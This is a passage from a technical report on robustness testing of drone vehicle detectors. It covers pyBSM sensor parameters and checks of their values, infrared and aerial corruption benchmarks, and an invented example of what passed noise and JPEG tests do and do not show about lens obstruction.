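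Official guidance describes test methods in general terms. The foreword to DoD's 2025 guide to developmental testing, the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, lists methods such as continuous testing, adversarial testing and "scientific test and analysis techniques", a defence term that covers designed experiments. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* includes a question about whether a programme's metrics suit the operational context, and refers programmes to JATIC. NRTK's documentation names the perturbations and gives their parameters.

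### The pyBSM sensor model

Many of NRTK's perturbers rely on pyBSM, a Python package that simulates how a particular camera would record a scene. pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* divides the process into the scene, the atmosphere, the optics, and the sensor with its electronics. The tester enters physical quantities instead of a severity from 1 to 5. The table shows some values from pyBSM's example configuration for a drone with its camera pointing straight down.

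| Group | Parameter | Value | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pixel spacing | 3.45 micrometres | Resolution |
| Sensor | Focal length | 24 mm | Field of view |
| Sensor | Lens opening | 8.75 mm | Light, diffraction blur |
| Sensor | Exposure time | 17 ms | Light, motion blur |
| Sensor | Electrons a pixel can hold | 11,105 | Noise, saturation |
| Sensor | Vibration (jitter) | 0.008 radians | Blur |
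| Sensor | Drift of the line of sight | 0.0025 | Motion blur |
| Scenario | Height | 100 m | Resolution, atmospheric blur |
| Scenario | Speed | 15 m/s | Turbulence blur |
| Scenario | Haze index | 1 (23 km visibility) | Contrast |
| Reference image | Ground width of one pixel | 14.6 mm | Scale |

pyBSM combines blur from turbulence, vibration, drift, diffraction, defocus and the sensor into one overall blur. For uniform blurs, the contrast that survives at each level of detail is the product of what each blur leaves:

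$$H(\nu) = \prod_k H_k(\nu).$$

If the lens preserves half the contrast of a fine stripe pattern and vibration preserves half of that, a quarter remains. At least for blur, testers can therefore predict the combined image from the separate effects, but they cannot predict the detector's accuracy on that image in the same way.

Physical units also let a tester check the settings by hand, and the example configuration shows why that is worthwhile. Height times pixel spacing divided by focal length gives a ground width of 14.4 mm per pixel, which agrees with the listed 14.6. Three other values look wrong:

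- The documentation describes the lens as f/4, meaning that its focal length is four times its opening. For a 24 mm lens the opening would be 6 mm, and the listed 8.75 mm would let in about twice as much light.
- One pixel spans about 0.00014 radians, so a vibration of 0.008 radians would smear each point with a standard deviation of about 56 pixels, or 0.8 m on the ground. Kitware's sample code for NRTK uses a value 1,000 times smaller.
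- At 15 m/s, the drone moves 26 cm during the exposure, which makes about 17 pixels of motion blur. The listed drift of 0.0025 is this movement in radians, but pyBSM defines the parameter as a rate in radians per second. Read as a rate, it gives a blur of only 0.3 pixels.

A tester who copied the configuration could simulate far too much vibration and almost no motion blur, and both errors would change which detectors passed.

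### Aerial and infrared images

Published corruption results for aerial images are harder to find than for everyday photographs. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) tests detectors on DroneVehicle, a collection of visible and infrared drone images of vehicles. Most benchmarks corrupt the whole frame, but one of its tests corrupts only part of it:

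$$x' = M \odot c(x) + (1-M) \odot x,$$

where the mask $M$ is 1 in the damaged region and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Blurring a central patch that covered a quarter of the frame left the baseline detector with 95.8% of its clean performance. With half the frame blurred it kept 93.0%, and the paper's own method kept 97.0%. Losses this small suggest that most vehicles inside the blurred patch were still visible. An opaque patch of the same size would hide them completely.

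Kitware has tested NRTK's sensor perturbations on RarePlanes, a public set of overhead images, and on non-public military-style imagery. Becker and colleagues also cite *HazyDet*, a benchmark for detection from drones in haze that uses depth information.

The infrared benchmarks Flir-C and LLVIP-C reuse ImageNet-C's corruptions, whose settings were designed for ordinary photographs and may not suit a thermal camera. According to pyBSM, a pixel in a typical visible-light sensor holds 4,000 to 10,000 electrons when full, and one in a long-wave infrared sensor holds 5 to 200 million. Photon noise in a pixel with $N$ electrons is $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the signal, which is 1% to 1.6% for a full visible-light pixel and less than 0.05% for a full infrared one. ImageNet-C's mildest shot noise is 13% of the signal at full brightness.

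A thermal camera often stretches small temperature differences to fill the display, which also amplifies the noise. Because most of the signal comes from the background, the noise is probably similar in dark and bright areas, whereas ImageNet-C's shot noise grows with brightness. NRTK's defaults are also meant for visible-light images, and according to its documentation, users should supply suitable optical parameters for infrared.

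### A drone detector that passes noise and JPEG tests

Suppose a drone's detector must find at least 80% of vehicles at a fixed false-alarm rate. The tester has 400 aerial photographs with 2,000 labelled vehicles, and applies Gaussian noise and JPEG compression to the photographs separately. The numbers are invented.

| Vehicles found (%) | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
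| Gaussian noise | 90 | 88 | 86 | 82 |
| JPEG compression | 90 | 89 | 88 | 86 |

The detector passes every condition. On a later flight, mud covers a fifth of the lens window. If vehicles are spread evenly over the frame, the mud hides a fifth of them, so the detector can find at most 72% (80% of the 90% it finds on clean images) and fails the requirement. Adding noise at severity 3 lowers this to about 66%, assuming the detector works normally in the clear part of the frame.

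Noise training may even make a model worse at handling mud on the lens. ANT, the noise training method from Rusak and colleagues, made ResNet-50 less accurate on images partly covered by a blank square. Mud also stays in the same place from frame to frame, so a hovering drone may never see a vehicle behind it. Noise changes between frames, so a tracking program can recover a vehicle that was hidden in one of them.

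The passed tests support some claims about the detector and not others.

| Claim | Support from the passed tests |
|---|---|
| On these photographs, the detector found at least 82% of vehicles with Gaussian noise or JPEG compression at severities 1 to 3, applied separately. | Full. This is the measured result. |
| It would do about as well on new photographs from the same camera, height and terrain, corrupted by the same programs. | Good, if the 400 photographs are a representative sample. The margin of error is at least 2 points. |
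| It would pass with shot noise of similar strength. | Some. The noises often behave alike, but a short test would settle the question. |
| It would pass with noise and compression together. | None. The tester did not run that pair. |
| It would pass with noise from the drone's own sensor. | Weak, until someone matches the simulated noise to measurements from that sensor. |
| It would pass with mud or water on the lens. | None. |
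| It is robust to degraded images. | None. The claim covers conditions that nobody tested. |

The tester may also not know how the developer trained the detector. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) notes that test engineers have to verify performance claims without seeing the model or its training data. If the developer trained on Gaussian noise, passing the noise test is even weaker evidence of robustness to other conditions.

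The tester could have learned of the gap from NRTK's list of risks, *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, which rates sensor noise as low in severity and water droplets on the lens as high. The list also includes dirt on the lens but names no perturbation for it. An older version of the page pointed to a "Spatter" function in another software package, which a tester could still use alongside NRTK's droplets.

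A better plan would include obstruction as a factor. Noise, compression and obstruction at three levels each, including "absent", make 27 conditions. With 400 photographs, that is 10,800 images, which take less than two minutes to process. This full factorial design also lets the tester estimate every interaction. Repeating the 18 obstructed conditions with ten mud patterns takes about 12 minutes. The program should apply the mud before the noise, because mud blocks light before it reaches the sensor, and should give the patches soft edges, because dirt on the lens window is far out of focus. A few flights over the same route with a clean window and then a muddy one would provide real images for checking the simulated mud.
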